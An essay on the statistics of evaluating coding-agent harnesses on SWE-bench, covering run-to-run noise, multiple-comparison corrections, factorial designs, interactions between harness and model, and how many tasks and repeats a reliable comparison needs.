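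The paper's repeated runs of the full agent help to narrow this down. Six runs each solved between 52 and 56 of the 300 tasks, but the set of solved tasks varied more than these totals suggest. A single run solved 17.94% of tasks on average, while at least one of two runs solved 23.89%. The second run therefore solves an additional 5.95% of all tasks, which the first missed, and by symmetry the first solves as many that the second missed. Two runs of the same agent thus disagree on about 11.9% of tasks, or 36 of the 300, even with the model's temperature set to zero to make its choices as predictable as possible.

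A lead of nine tasks is significant only if at most 17 tasks are discordant, or 19 with the mid-p test. For so few to be discordant, the agent without the linter would have to match the original agent's results more closely than two runs of the original match each other. A split of around 23 to 14, with a p-value of 0.19, is much more plausible than 9 to 0.

There is other evidence for the linter. On the full SWE-bench, 51.7% of runs included at least one edit that it rejected. An attempt at editing had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, which fell to 57.2% after one rejection. Bad edits were clearly a common problem for GPT-4 Turbo, and a tool that catches them early is a sensible remedy. (Failed edits may also be more common on hard tasks, so these rates don't measure the linter's effect.)

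If papers included task-by-task outcomes for every ablation, readers would not have to guess the split. They could also run a paired test, reweight repositories or check whether one project produced the whole effect. For SWE-agent's nine versions, this would take only a very small file of 2,700 entries, each marked solved or failed.

*Understanding Software Engineering Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (Ceka, Pujar and colleagues, 2025) uses such records from SWE-bench's public archive of submissions to compare five agents on the 261 Verified tasks that an engineer would need 15 minutes to an hour to fix. Together the agents solved 176 tasks, but only 26 of those were solved by all five. OpenHands and Agentless solved similar numbers, about 115 and 111, but their results must differ on at least 34 tasks. Agentless solved 15 that none of the other four did, so OpenHands must have solved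 at least 19 that Agentless did not to finish about four ahead.

Ceka and colleagues attribute the low overlap to the agents' different designs, but some of it is probably due to random variation between runs. SWE-agent's six runs with the same configuration solved 98 different tasks in total, and no single run solved more than 56.

### A lucky baseline

All eight of SWE-agent's variants scored below the full agent. If no component made any difference, the chance of this result would be 1 in 9, ignoring ties, because the eight comparisons share one baseline and each of the nine agents would be equally likely to score highest. If each comparison had its own fresh baseline run, the chance would be 1 in 256.

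The disagreement between identical runs shows how much a baseline score can vary by chance. When two identical runs disagree on 36 tasks, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of √36, or 6 tasks, which is 2.0 points. A single run's score has a standard deviation of 6/√2 tasks, or 1.4 points. One baseline run in twenty would then score at least 2.3 points too high, which would inflate every component's apparent benefit by at least 2.3 points, as much as the entire benefit reported for the search commands.

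The six totals varied less than this, with a standard deviation of about 0.5 points. If outcomes on different tasks are independent, totals this close should occur only about 2% of the time. The narrow range is therefore probably luck, and the larger number is safer for planning.

SWE-agent's baseline run solved 54 tasks, close to the average of 53.8 over the six runs, so its score wasn't due to luck. Using that average as the baseline would lower the standard error of each comparison only from 2.0 to about 1.5 points, because most of the remaining noise comes from the variants' single runs. The two losses of 3 points would still be just short of significance on these 300 tasks.

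Repeating the baseline makes every comparison more precise, because all the variants are compared with it. With k variants and a fixed budget, precision is highest when the baseline gets about √k times as many runs as each variant, or nearly three times as many for eight variants. Two extra baseline runs on Lite would add 600 runs to the original 2,700 and lower the standard error to 1.6 points. Reaching the same precision by repeating every version equally would take 1,350 extra runs.

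Choosing the baseline because it scored best causes a similar error. Suppose a team runs eight equally good configurations on the 300 tasks, calls the winner its full agent and presents the other seven as ablations. With a standard deviation of 1.4 points per run, the winner's score will be about 2 points too high on average, and the seven differences will look like the benefits of seven design choices.

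Yang, Jimenez and colleagues avoided this by choosing their settings on other tasks. They tried eight combinations of temperature, window size and history on 37 tasks from SWE-bench's separate development set, with five runs of each. The best combination solved the task in 28 of 185 runs. The second-best, which differed only in keeping the full history, did so in 26, so the choice between them was close to chance. But because the runs on Lite were new, any luck in the selection didn't carry over to the baseline's score on Lite.

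Even when tuned on separate tasks, the full agent has an advantage because its other settings suit the component under test. Removing the component without retuning the rest can therefore exaggerate its value. With Claude 3 Opus, the full history tied for first place on the development tasks when it had a 200-line window and a higher temperature, but with the ablation's settings it scored 2.7 points less than the winner.

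### Holm's correction for many comparisons

The paper compares the full agent with eight variants and with the shell-only agent, with and without a demonstration, for ten comparisons in total. Ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of at least one false positive when nothing makes a difference. For the eight variants alone, the chance is 34%, or about 25% once we account for their shared baseline, the full agent. Sharing a baseline also makes false positives tend to occur together, because one lucky run of the full agent can make several useless components look significant.

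Holm's procedure keeps the chance of any false positive at 5% or less. The team sorts the eight p-values from smallest to largest, then compares the first with 0.05/8, the second with 0.05/7, and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its threshold and treats that comparison and all later ones as unconfirmed.

To see why this works, suppose that five of the eight components are useless. Before the procedure accepts a useless component, it can accept at most the three useful ones, so the threshold for the first useless one is at most 0.05/5, or 0.01. The probability that at least one of the five useless components has a p-value below 0.01 is at most 5 × 0.01, or 5%. This argument doesn't require the comparisons to be independent, so the procedure is valid even though they share a baseline.

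SWE-agent's p-values depend on how many tasks each configuration solved that the other did not, and these counts are unpublished. The table assumes 40 or 41 such discordant tasks in each comparison, slightly more than between repeated runs of the same configuration, and uses the asymptotic McNemar test.

| Variant | Tasks lost | p-value | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No `edit` command | 23 | 0.0003 | 0.0063 | confirmed |
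| Matches one at a time | 18 | 0.0044 | 0.0071 | confirmed |
| Whole file in viewer | 16 | 0.011 | 0.0083 | stop |
| 30 lines in viewer | 11 | 0.086 | | unconfirmed |
| No linter | 9 | 0.16 | | unconfirmed |
| Full history | 9 | 0.16 | | unconfirmed |
| No search commands | 7 | 0.27 | | unconfirmed |
| No demonstration | 5 | 0.44 | | unconfirmed |

Without a correction, the whole-file viewer would also count as significantly worse. Including the two shell-only agents, which lost 21 and 32 tasks, doesn't change the outcome, but the number of discordant tasks does. With 36 discordant tasks, the whole-file result is also significant after the correction, and with 46, only the `edit` result is. The evidence for a special editor is therefore solid for this model and these tasks, but the evidence for half of the other choices is weak.

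A correction makes small effects even harder to detect, so a team with one main question should name the comparison that answers it in advance and test it at the full 5% level. The team can then apply Holm's procedure to the rest.

### The shell catches up

In July 2025 the SWE-bench team announced that mini-SWE-agent, an agent of about 100 lines of Python, had solved 65% of Verified. It has only the shell as a tool and keeps the full history, whereas SWE-agent's ablation had favoured an editor, search commands, a viewer and a shortened history. It later passed 74% with Gemini 3 Pro, and its developers, who include the SWE-agent team, now consider much of the special interface unnecessary. In September 2026 the evaluation company Vals AI listed Claude Opus 5 at 97% with mini-SWE-agent.

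The 2024 ablation measured what the tools did for GPT-4 Turbo, so these scores don't contradict it. They also don't show that the tools now add nothing, since showing that would require running the same model with and without them. Verified has also become poorly suited to detecting a benefit. If a model solves 97% of tasks with only a shell, tools can add at most 3 points, and some of that 97% may come from memorised solutions.

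The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* comes closer to a direct test by running OpenAI's models both in Codex CLI, the company's own coding harness, and in a harness with only a command line. Codex CLI was ahead by 25 points with GPT-5 but only 4 with GPT-5.4. The smaller versions of GPT-5.4 still scored 12 and 15 points higher in Codex CLI, so weaker models may need help from the harness that stronger ones don't. The two harnesses differ in many ways, so the gap can't be attributed to any one component.

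*Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) found no detectable gain from adding specialised tools to a shell on office tasks. Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) compared tool sets on coding tasks and found no significant difference in resolution rates. Some additions may still help. *Harness Engineering* (2026) describes a system by Lin and colleagues that starts with only a shell and revises its own harness. In their ablation, long-term memory raised the score by 5.6 points and new tools raised it by 3.3, while a new system prompt alone lowered it by 2.3.

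Mini-SWE-agent is a natural baseline for experiments that add a component because it is so simple. But using its published scores instead of running the baseline again is risky. The SWE-bench team warns that results from releases 1 and 2 of mini-SWE-agent aren't necessarily comparable, since release 1 reads commands from the model's text and release 2 uses the model's built-in format for calling tools. The temperature setting also changed. A team that uses a leaderboard score as its baseline could mistake the effect of either change for the effect of its new component.

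## Eighteen harness and model pairings on the same 100 tasks

Codex CLI's shrinking lead over a plain command line suggests that the benefit of a harness can depend heavily on the model it runs. Measuring this requires testing several models in several harnesses. In October 2026, Zhao and colleagues published a study that paired six harnesses with three models and ran all 18 pairings on the same 100 Verified tasks, for 1,800 graded runs. A design that covers every combination is called *crossed*, or full factorial.

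Four of the harnesses (OpenCode, OpenHands, mini-SWE-agent and SWE-agent) let the model choose each action. AutoCodeRover has the model search the code for relevant classes and methods and then write a fix. Agentless takes the model through fixed stages and doesn't let it run commands. AutoCodeRover ran without its regression tests and Agentless produced only a single untested fix, so their scores may understate what the complete versions can do.

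Qwen3-Coder-Next, the largest of the three models, has 80 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion at a time. GLM-4.7-Flash has 30 billion and reasons before it answers. Devstral-Small has 24 billion, and its developers built it with the maintainers of OpenHands.

### A sample tilted towards small repositories

Zhao and colleagues drew the tasks at random, first balancing the number of tasks across repositories, then following quotas for each combination of repository and difficulty in proportion to the full benchmark. They removed tasks with grading defects, including some found during the runs, and drew replacements where needed.

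The number of tasks per repository falls between a proportional and an equal allocation. Django has 33 tasks instead of the 46 it would have in a proportional sample, SymPy has 11 instead of 15, and Pylint has 4 instead of 2. The difficulty mix stayed close to Verified's, with 35 tasks under 15 minutes, 56 between 15 minutes and an hour, and 9 over an hour.

To estimate a resolution rate for all of Verified, each Django task would need a weight of 231/33, or 7, and each Pylint task a weight of 10/4, or 2.5. Unequal weights make the estimate noisier. If outcomes vary equally within every repository, the variance compared with a proportional sample of 100 is

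100 × Σ W_h² / n_h = 1.16,

where W_h is a repository's share of Verified and n_h its number of sampled tasks. The variance is 16% higher, so the weighted sample is worth about 86 proportionally drawn tasks. Leaving out the weights causes a modest bias instead. A pairing that solves Django tasks 10 points more often than the others would score 1.3 points too low.

Zhao and colleagues report unweighted scores and say that these describe the subset, not the full benchmark. This is reasonable for a study of differences between pairings. The disproportionate sample also helps with claims about Python projects in general, because with a correlation of 0.05 within repositories, as in the earlier examples, it gives about as much information as 57 independent tasks, roughly a quarter more than a proportional sample.

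### When a harness's lead depends on the model

The table shows how many of the 100 tasks each pairing solved.

| Harness | Qwen3-Coder-Next | GLM-4.7-Flash | Devstral-Small | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 63 | 42 | 54 | 53.0 |
| OpenCode | 61 | 51 | 44 | 52.0 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 57 | 49 | 22 | 42.7 |
| SWE-agent | 22 | 51 | 31 | 34.7 |
| Agentless | 39 | 23 | 17 | 26.3 |
| AutoCodeRover | 19 | 28 | 27 | 24.7 |
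| Average | 43.5 | 40.7 | 32.5 | 38.9 |

OpenHands solved 41 more tasks than SWE-agent with Qwen3-Coder-Next and 23 more with Devstral-Small, but 9 fewer with GLM-4.7-Flash. If harness and model did not interact, the gap would be the same for all three models, apart from chance. Subtracting SWE-agent's average disadvantage from Qwen3-Coder-Next's average score predicts 39 solved tasks for that pairing, but it solved 22.

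The study's totals limit how much of this could be chance. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, all six harnesses together solved 79 tasks. OpenHands solved 63 and SWE-agent 22, which adds up to 85, so at least six tasks were solved by both. That leaves at most 57 tasks that only OpenHands solved and 16 that only SWE-agent solved, and even that split has a p-value below 0.0001. The same reasoning gives a split of at most 33–10 with Devstral-Small (p below 0.001). With GLM-4.7-Flash, the split could be anywhere from 9–0 to 20–11, with a p-value between 0.004 and 0.15, so SWE-agent's lead there may be luck.

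The change in the gap is better established than the lead of nine. The gap changes by 50 points between Qwen3-Coder-Next and GLM-4.7-Flash, with a standard error of at most 13 points however the disagreements are distributed across tasks. The clearest reversal is between another pair of harnesses, SWE-agent and Agentless. SWE-agent solves 17 fewer tasks than Agentless with Qwen3-Coder-Next and 28 more with GLM-4.7-Flash. The p-values for these two differences are at most about 0.025 and 0.0001, but the first is weak evidence given how many comparisons were searched.

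Differences between the harness averages account for 56% of the variation among the 18 scores, differences between the model averages for 10%, and interactions between harness and model for 34%. Chance probably accounts for no more than about 5 of those 34 percentage points.

With interactions this large, an average over models can be far from the result with any one of them. OpenHands leads SWE-agent by 18 points on average, but its lead is not close to 18 with any of the three models. OpenHands and OpenCode have almost the same average, 53 and 52, but OpenHands is 10 tasks ahead with Devstral-Small and 9 behind with GLM-4.7-Flash, though both gaps are too small to be sure of. A team that has already chosen its model needs only that model's column. The averages are more useful to the developer of a harness that many people will use with different models, and only if the models in the study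 resemble the ones those people use.

Token use also depends on the pairing. With OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder-Next used 15.6 million tokens per solved task, counting failed runs, and Devstral-Small used 4.3 million. Qwen3-Coder-Next solved nine more tasks but used about four times as many tokens in total.

### Other crossed studies

Studies that repeated their runs also found interactions between harness and model. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in each of three harnesses on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves web browsing and reading files. The plan, published before the experiment, called for three attempts per question. The effect of the harness differed between models (p < 0.0001).

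On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy ranged from 56% to 84% across three harnesses, the widest range of any model, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness. These figures exclude attempts affected by a fault in the provider's software. Counting those attempts as failures halves the gap to 14 points. The weakest of the three harnesses also had different tools, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of how the harness organises the work.

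*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) ran seven harnesses with three models on 350 tasks, three times each, for a total of 22,050 runs. Hermes Agent had the highest average with all three models, while some of the other harnesses ranked differently depending on the model.

Gaps between mature harnesses tend to be much smaller than 40 points. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev) found differences of 0 to 8 points between harnesses within each of two models on 50 terminal tasks. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) tested Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode with seven models. For the four models run on about 445 Verified tasks, eight of the twelve gaps between harnesses were within 5 points at 90% confidence.

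In one exception, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points on this set when paired with Qwen3.8-27B. The apparent cause was how it handled responses that reached the maximum length. Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. Thirty-four of OpenCode's runs ended at the maximum, and 33 of them failed. With a higher maximum, its successes on the affected tasks rose from 86 to 99 of 146 attempts (p = 0.076), which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. A flaw like this hurts only models that write long responses, so it produces an interaction between harness and model.

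Zhao and colleagues also tested OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, and the gaps between them were 4, 2 and 22 tasks. Most of the study's very large gaps involve SWE-agent or one of the two reduced harnesses.

### Using each run more than once

In the crossed design, each pairing's 100 runs count toward several comparisons. For example, the runs of OpenHands with Devstral-Small help compare OpenHands with five other harnesses and Devstral-Small with two other models. The 1,800 runs support 45 comparisons between harnesses and 18 between models. Running each comparison separately would take 12,600 runs.

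Agricultural researchers worked out the theory of factorial experiments in the 1920s and 1930s. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the statisticians Ronald Fisher and Frank Yates. Fisher argued that crossing factors measures each one as precisely as an experiment devoted to it alone, and also reveals interactions between them. A result that holds while other conditions vary is also a better basis for generalising.

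Suppose a team crosses a search tool with a memory component. It runs four versions of its agent, with neither component, with each one alone and with both. Let y₀, y_S, y_M and y_SM be their scores. Search adds y_S − y₀ without memory and y_SM − y_M with it. Yates defined the *main effect* of search as the average of the two, and the interaction as half their difference:

main effect = ½[(y_SM − y_M) + (y_S − y₀)]

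interaction = ½[(y_SM − y_M) − (y_S − y₀)].

The same formulas apply to two harnesses and two models. OpenHands scores 41 points higher than SWE-agent with Qwen3-Coder-Next and 9 points lower with GLM-4.7-Flash, so the main effect of using OpenHands instead of SWE-agent is 16 points and the interaction is 25 points.

The table gives the precision of a two-by-two design with 100 tasks, assuming any two versions disagree on 20% of the tasks and the disagreements are unrelated.

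| Quantity | Standard error | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of search without memory | 4.5 points | 12.5 points |
| Main effect of search | 3.2 points | 8.9 points |
| Full difference between the two effects | 6.3 points | 17.7 points |

The main effect is more precise because it uses all 400 runs. Testing one component at a time would take 600 runs, with three versions on 200 tasks, to measure both components as precisely. But the main effect is useful to the team only if search helps about as much with memory as without it. The heart-attack trial ISIS-2 relied on the same kind of assumption when it gave 17,187 patients streptokinase, aspirin, both or neither. Every patient counted towards the estimates for both drugs, so the trial needed fewer patients than a three-group trial, and the two benefits appeared to be additive.

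Interactions usually take far more data. Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, supposes that the difference between two effects is half as large as their average. Its standard error is twice as large, so the ratio of signal to noise is a quarter of the main effect's, and matching it takes 4², or 16, times the sample. (Yates's interaction has the same standard error as a main effect, but only because he halved the difference.)

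If a typical component such as search adds 3.75 points with one model and 2.25 with another, detecting the average effect of 3 points takes about 870 tasks, and detecting the difference of 1.5 points takes about 14,000. A study with 80% power for the average has only 10% power for the difference. Gelman adds that the few estimated differences that reach significance would be, on average, more than three times too large.

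The rule depends on the interaction being small. If an effect is 40 in one group and zero in the other, the difference between the effects is as easy to detect as the average, and the average is no longer very interesting. The comparison of OpenHands and SWE-agent is even more extreme, because the interaction of 25 points is larger than the main effect of 16. A crossed study with 100 tasks is therefore a good way to find a harness that breaks down with one model, but it can't show whether a useful component helps one model slightly more than another.

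### Running only half the combinations

Each added component doubles the number of combinations. Five components give 32 combinations, which take 3,200 runs at 100 tasks each. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components, labeled T, SR, R, M and P, with the small model Llama-3.1-8B on 100 questions from HotpotQA. It scored each answer from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the correct one.

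The agent with all five components scored 0.210, and the agent with only T scored 0.284. Removing SR from the full agent lowered the score by 0.068, but adding SR to the agent with only T also lowered it, by 0.067. Removing components one at a time from the full agent would have made SR look valuable and would not have tested the best version.

A *fractional* design tests a chosen subset of the combinations. For example, a team that can run only four of the eight versions of an agent with three optional components might choose the three versions with one component each and the version with all three.

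| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Search only | 44 |
| Memory only | 42 |
| Linter only | 40 |
| All three | 54 |

Each component is present in two versions and absent from two. The average score is 49 with search and 41 without it, so search appears to add 8 points, but its true benefit could be only 4. Suppose the bare agent scores 40, search always adds 4, memory adds 2, the linter adds nothing by itself, and memory and the linter together add another 8. These assumptions give exactly the scores in the table. The estimate for search then includes half of the joint benefit of memory and the linter, because they appear together in one of the two versions with search and in neither of the versions without it.

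This is called *aliasing*. As *Causal Inference for Multiple Treatments using Fractional Factorial Designs* (2019) explains, the four-version design can estimate main effects with few runs only if interactions between pairs of components are negligible. Designers usually prefer to test a larger fraction of the possible versions, so that main effects are mixed only with interactions among three or more components, which they expect to be small.

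Ho, Liu and colleagues used such a design in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026). Their coding agent writes input files for a geology simulator, and a score from 0 to 1 measures how similar the files are to a reference. The agent has four optional components, so there are 16 possible versions. They ran eight of these, three times each on 17 tasks. Each component was present in four of the eight versions, and each pair of components appeared together in two.

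The four versions with document retrieval averaged 0.880 and the four without it averaged 0.917, so retrieval seemed to hurt performance. The other three effects were within 0.011 of zero. Each estimate compares four versions with four others, so its standard error is half that of a comparison between two single versions. A one-at-a-time ablation would need about 20 versions' worth of runs to reach the same precision.

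Ho and colleagues also ran a ninth version, with everything except retrieval. Adding up the main effects gives a predicted score of 0.923, and the actual score was 0.911. The ninth version's three runs had a standard deviation of 0.018, so this difference is unremarkable. But the first eight versions aren't enough to separate the interactions between pairs of components. For example, the interaction between retrieval and the final validity check can't be distinguished from the interaction between the other two components.

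The HotpotQA results make it possible to compare a fraction of the full design with the whole. The second column below uses only the 16 versions with an odd number of components.

| Component | Main effect from all 32 versions | Main effect from 16 versions |
|---|---|---|
| T | +0.162 | +0.158 |
| SR | +0.012 | +0.003 |
| R | +0.006 | +0.004 |
| M | −0.019 | −0.016 |
| P | −0.033 | −0.051 |

Half of the runs lead to the same conclusions, that T matters most, SR and R make little difference on average, and M and P may do harm. But the averages don't show that SR has opposite effects in the full agent and the agent with only T, so a team should run a fraction of the combinations to discard weak components and then test the promising combinations directly. Walwyn and colleagues describe a clinical research trial that took the same approach. It tested 32 of the 64 combinations of six changes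 to the feedback given to hospital staff, to choose candidates for later trials.

Components with more than two settings need other designs. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) chose harnesses for training a model so that every pair of settings from two different components appeared equally often. With three settings per component, this takes at least nine harnesses. Nine are enough for four components, which have 81 possible combinations.

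Such fractional designs would not have saved Zhao and colleagues many runs. The designs assume that most interactions are small, but Zhao and colleagues set out to measure an interaction, namely how each harness depends on its model. Cutting the number of tasks would have been a better way to save runs, since it keeps all 18 pairings.

### What one run per pairing can support

Zhao and colleagues kept one final attempt for each pairing and task, so the data don't directly measure run noise. They advise readers to rely on broad patterns instead of small differences. Ten of the 45 gaps between harnesses are smaller than six tasks, which is too small to be significant in the exact McNemar test. OpenHands's 63-to-61 lead over OpenCode with Qwen3-Coder-Next is one of them.

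Small gaps between harnesses can be unreliable even with a larger sample. Liu and Han ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash twice on about 445 tasks with the three harnesses they tested. In the first run, the harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 3.4 points, which was significant after Holm's correction (p = 0.024). Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

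Run noise can't explain a gap of 41 tasks, but execution limits might explain part of it. Every run had a limit of 262,144 generated tokens, and each harness also had its own limits, which weren't equivalent. Zhao and colleagues changed some of these during the study because runs were taking too long. Setting the limits in a pilot on other tasks would have kept the results from influencing them.

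SWE-agent with Qwen3-Coder-Next is the pairing most exposed to this problem. About 74 of its 78 failures were runs that stalled, repeated themselves or ran out of budget. These labels are approximate, because the two Claude models that assigned them agreed on only 71% of the study's 1,100 failures, and one of them settled the rest. To erase OpenHands's 41-task lead, more than half of the 74 runs would need to succeed under looser limits, even if OpenHands gained nothing. That seems unlikely, because the pairing's median run already made 169 model calls, the most of any pairing. The gap is good evidence that the pairing worked badly as configured, but weaker evidence about SWE-agent's design.

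With Qwen3-Coder-Next, the six harnesses between them solved 79 tasks, 16 more than OpenHands alone. The equivalent gains were 11 tasks with GLM-4.7-Flash and 10 with Devstral-Small. These gains may reflect different strengths among the harnesses, but six attempts at a task also give a model more chances to succeed by luck. In 2024, six identical SWE-agent runs combined scored 14 percentage points higher than the best single run.

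Liu and Han tested whether a harness wins the same tasks twice. They compared pairs of harnesses running two Qwen models on 45 hard tasks. In 12 cases, the two harnesses disagreed in both the first and the second run. The same harness won both times in five of those cases, about what chance would produce. When they compared the two models within one harness, the same model won both times in 10 of 15 cases. This is a small test, but it suggests that models differ more reliably than harnesses in which tasks they can solve. Repeating Zhao and colleagues' test of OpenHands with Qwen3-Coder-Next would take 100 runs and show how many of the 16 additional tasks the same pairing can solve by trying again.

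## Ten repeated runs of SWE-bench Verified

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured run noise by running twelve configurations ten times each on all 500 Verified tasks, for 60,000 runs in total. The configurations covered every combination of three models, two harnesses and two temperature settings.

Qwen3-32B is a general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters. DeepSWE-preview is the same model after further training on coding tasks inside the R2E-Gym harness. Devstral-2 has 123 billion parameters and specialises in coding. The other harness, nano-agent, is the researchers' own minimal program, which none of the models could have been trained on. The table shows the average resolution rate over ten runs and the standard deviation between runs, in percentage points.

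| Model | Harness | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% (0.7) | 16.4% (1.2) |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% (1.4) | 22.3% (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% (1.0) | 20.4% (1.0) |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% (1.5) | 19.2% (1.5) |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% (1.1) | 63.8% (1.6) |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% (1.5) | 35.4% (1.7) |

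Across the twelve configurations, the gap between the best and worst of ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. That gap would widen with more runs, so the standard deviation is a better basis for planning. The median standard deviation is about 1.5 points, though with only ten runs, each configuration's estimate has an error of roughly 25%.

Luck can't explain the largest gaps in the table. Devstral-2 solves 29 points more in nano-agent than in R2E-Gym, while the other two models do better in R2E-Gym at their recommended temperatures, so the effect of the harness again depends on the model. But many papers report improvements of two or three points from single runs. If each score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 2.1, and two runs of the same agent will differ by three points or more about one time in six.

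Newer models' scores also vary between runs. *EvoWeb* (2026) repeated its evaluation of models from Anthropic and OpenAI three times on 32 web applications, scoring each from 0 to 1. The standard deviation was 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 but about 0.025 for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Strong models can differ in how consistent they are, so a team has to measure the variation in the model it uses.

### How one word changes the outcome

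A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. Once two runs differ by a single token, every later token can differ too. In an agent, the difference also spreads through tool calls, because a different search command can return different files for the model to read.

Bjarnason and colleagues trace this in a Django task that asks for a way to loop over the pages of a `Paginator` object. Two runs of Qwen3-32B in nano-agent at temperature 0 were identical for the first 93 tokens. At token 94, one run continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first run then assumed where the class was and searched inside one file. It found the right file but inserted the new method in the wrong place, which broke the syntax. The second run searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task. The example shows that a small difference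 in wording can put two runs on different paths, but it can't prove that the wording caused the failure, since the runs went on making separate choices afterwards.

The median position of the first difference fell within about the first 1% of a run for both models at both temperatures. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, it was token 5 at the recommended temperature and token 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, it was token 9 and token 32, respectively. The researchers expect longer tasks to amplify the differences, which is plausible, but they didn't test this. They also didn't test harnesses that summarise or shorten old messages, since both of theirs keep the full history.

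### Why temperature 0 doesn't help

Even at temperature 0, where the model always takes the most likely token, the same prompt can give different answers. Computers round the results of long sums, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions, which can change with the hardware and with the number of other requests the server is handling. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks. Timing differences in the tools can also change the text that the model reads.

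None of the six pairings in the table had a smaller standard deviation at temperature 0. Outcomes also varied at temperature 0 in *WatchPoint* (2026), where a simulated user helps a coding agent only after its first attempt fails. The first attempts with and without this user therefore come from identical agents, yet 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) changed between solved and failed.

Lowering the temperature can also make an agent perform worse. At temperature 0, DeepSWE-preview lost 11 points in one harness and 15 in the other. An ablation at that setting would have measured the value of its components in a much worse agent than the one people use.

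Even if temperature 0 removed the run noise, the comparison might be no more precise. Miller gives the example of true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0 the model always gives its more likely answer, so every chance becomes 0 or 1. The variance of a single answer is 1/4 at either temperature. At the normal temperature, two thirds of this variance is run noise, which repeated runs can average out, but at temperature 0 all of it is variation between questions, which repeats can't reduce. Wang found this pattern in results on CRUXEval, a test of code reasoning. Run noise was the larger part at temperature 0.8 and the choice of questions was the larger part at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

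### Nine runs for two points, 36 for one

To find how many repeats a comparison needs, Bjarnason and colleagues treat the score of each full pass over the benchmark as one measurement. Let σ be the standard deviation between passes and d the true gain. With R passes per configuration, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/R), because both averages vary. For significance at the 5% level with 80% power, d has to be 2.80 standard errors, as in the earlier formula for tasks. Solving for R gives

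R = 2 × 2.80² × σ² / d² = 15.7 × σ² / d².

With σ = 1.5 points, detecting a gain of 2 points takes 15.7 × 2.25 / 4 = 8.8 passes, rounded up to 9, and detecting a gain of 1 point takes 36.

| Gain to detect | σ = 0.7 (lowest observed) | σ = 1.5 (median) | σ = 1.8 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Nine passes with each of two configurations take 9,000 runs, which cost about $29,000 at the median price of $3.26 per run. Thirty-six passes with each would cost about $117,000. The small entries are also too low, because the formula assumes that σ is already known. A team cannot estimate σ from one pass per configuration. Using a t-test, which allows for estimating σ from the same data, raises the requirement from nine passes to about ten.

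A larger problem is that every pass covers the same 500 tasks, so the variation between passes includes run noise but not the noise from the choice of tasks. Nine passes are enough to establish a two-point gain on Verified's own tasks, but not on bugs of this kind in general. The shortfall can be calculated once the two sources of noise are separated.

### From 500 tasks to 100

If an agent solves a given task with probability p, the outcome of one run has a variance of p(1 − p), which is zero for a task it always solves or always fails and 0.25 for a task it solves half the time. Let V be the average of p(1 − p) over the tasks, which measures one agent's run noise on a typical task. (Earlier sections used V for the variance of the paired difference.) The score over n tasks has a run-to-run variance of V/n, so a standard deviation of 0.015 on 500 tasks gives V = 500 × 0.015², or about 0.11.

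The same agent on fewer tasks has the same V but less averaging.

| Tasks | Standard deviation of one run's score | Of the difference between two single runs |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.5 points | 2.1 points |
| 300 | 1.9 points | 2.7 points |
| 100 | 3.4 points | 4.7 points |
| 50 | 4.7 points | 6.7 points |

On 100 tasks, two runs of exactly the same agent will differ by at least five solved tasks about a third of the time.

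Two runs of the same configuration disagree on a share 2V of the tasks, because each task has a probability p(1 − p) that only the first run succeeds and the same probability that only the second does. With V = 0.11, that is 22% of tasks. The share was about 12% for SWE-agent in 2024 and in *WatchPoint*, which puts V near 0.06 and lowers the values in the last column of the table by about a quarter. McNemar's test already accounts for these random disagreements, because they are among the discordant tasks it counts.

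### More tasks or more repeats

Let δ be the difference between two agents' chances of success on one task, and let T be the variance of δ across tasks. If a tool raises the chance of success by 45 percentage points on one task in ten and has no effect on the rest, T is about 0.018. If the tool helped equally on every task, T would be zero, however much the tasks differed in difficulty.

Each agent runs each task K times. The average of K runs has a variance of p(1 − p)/K, which comes to V/K for a typical task. The two agents' random choices are independent, so their variances add, and the measured difference on a task has a run noise of 2V/K on top of the true variation T. Averaging over n tasks gives

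Var = (T + 2V/K) / n.

Now fix the number of runs per agent at N = nK. Replacing n with N/K gives

Var = (K × T + 2V) / N.

The run noise depends only on the total number of runs, not on how the team divides them among tasks. For a fixed total, the noise from the choice of tasks grows with K, the number of runs per task. The most precise design is therefore to run as many tasks as possible once each.

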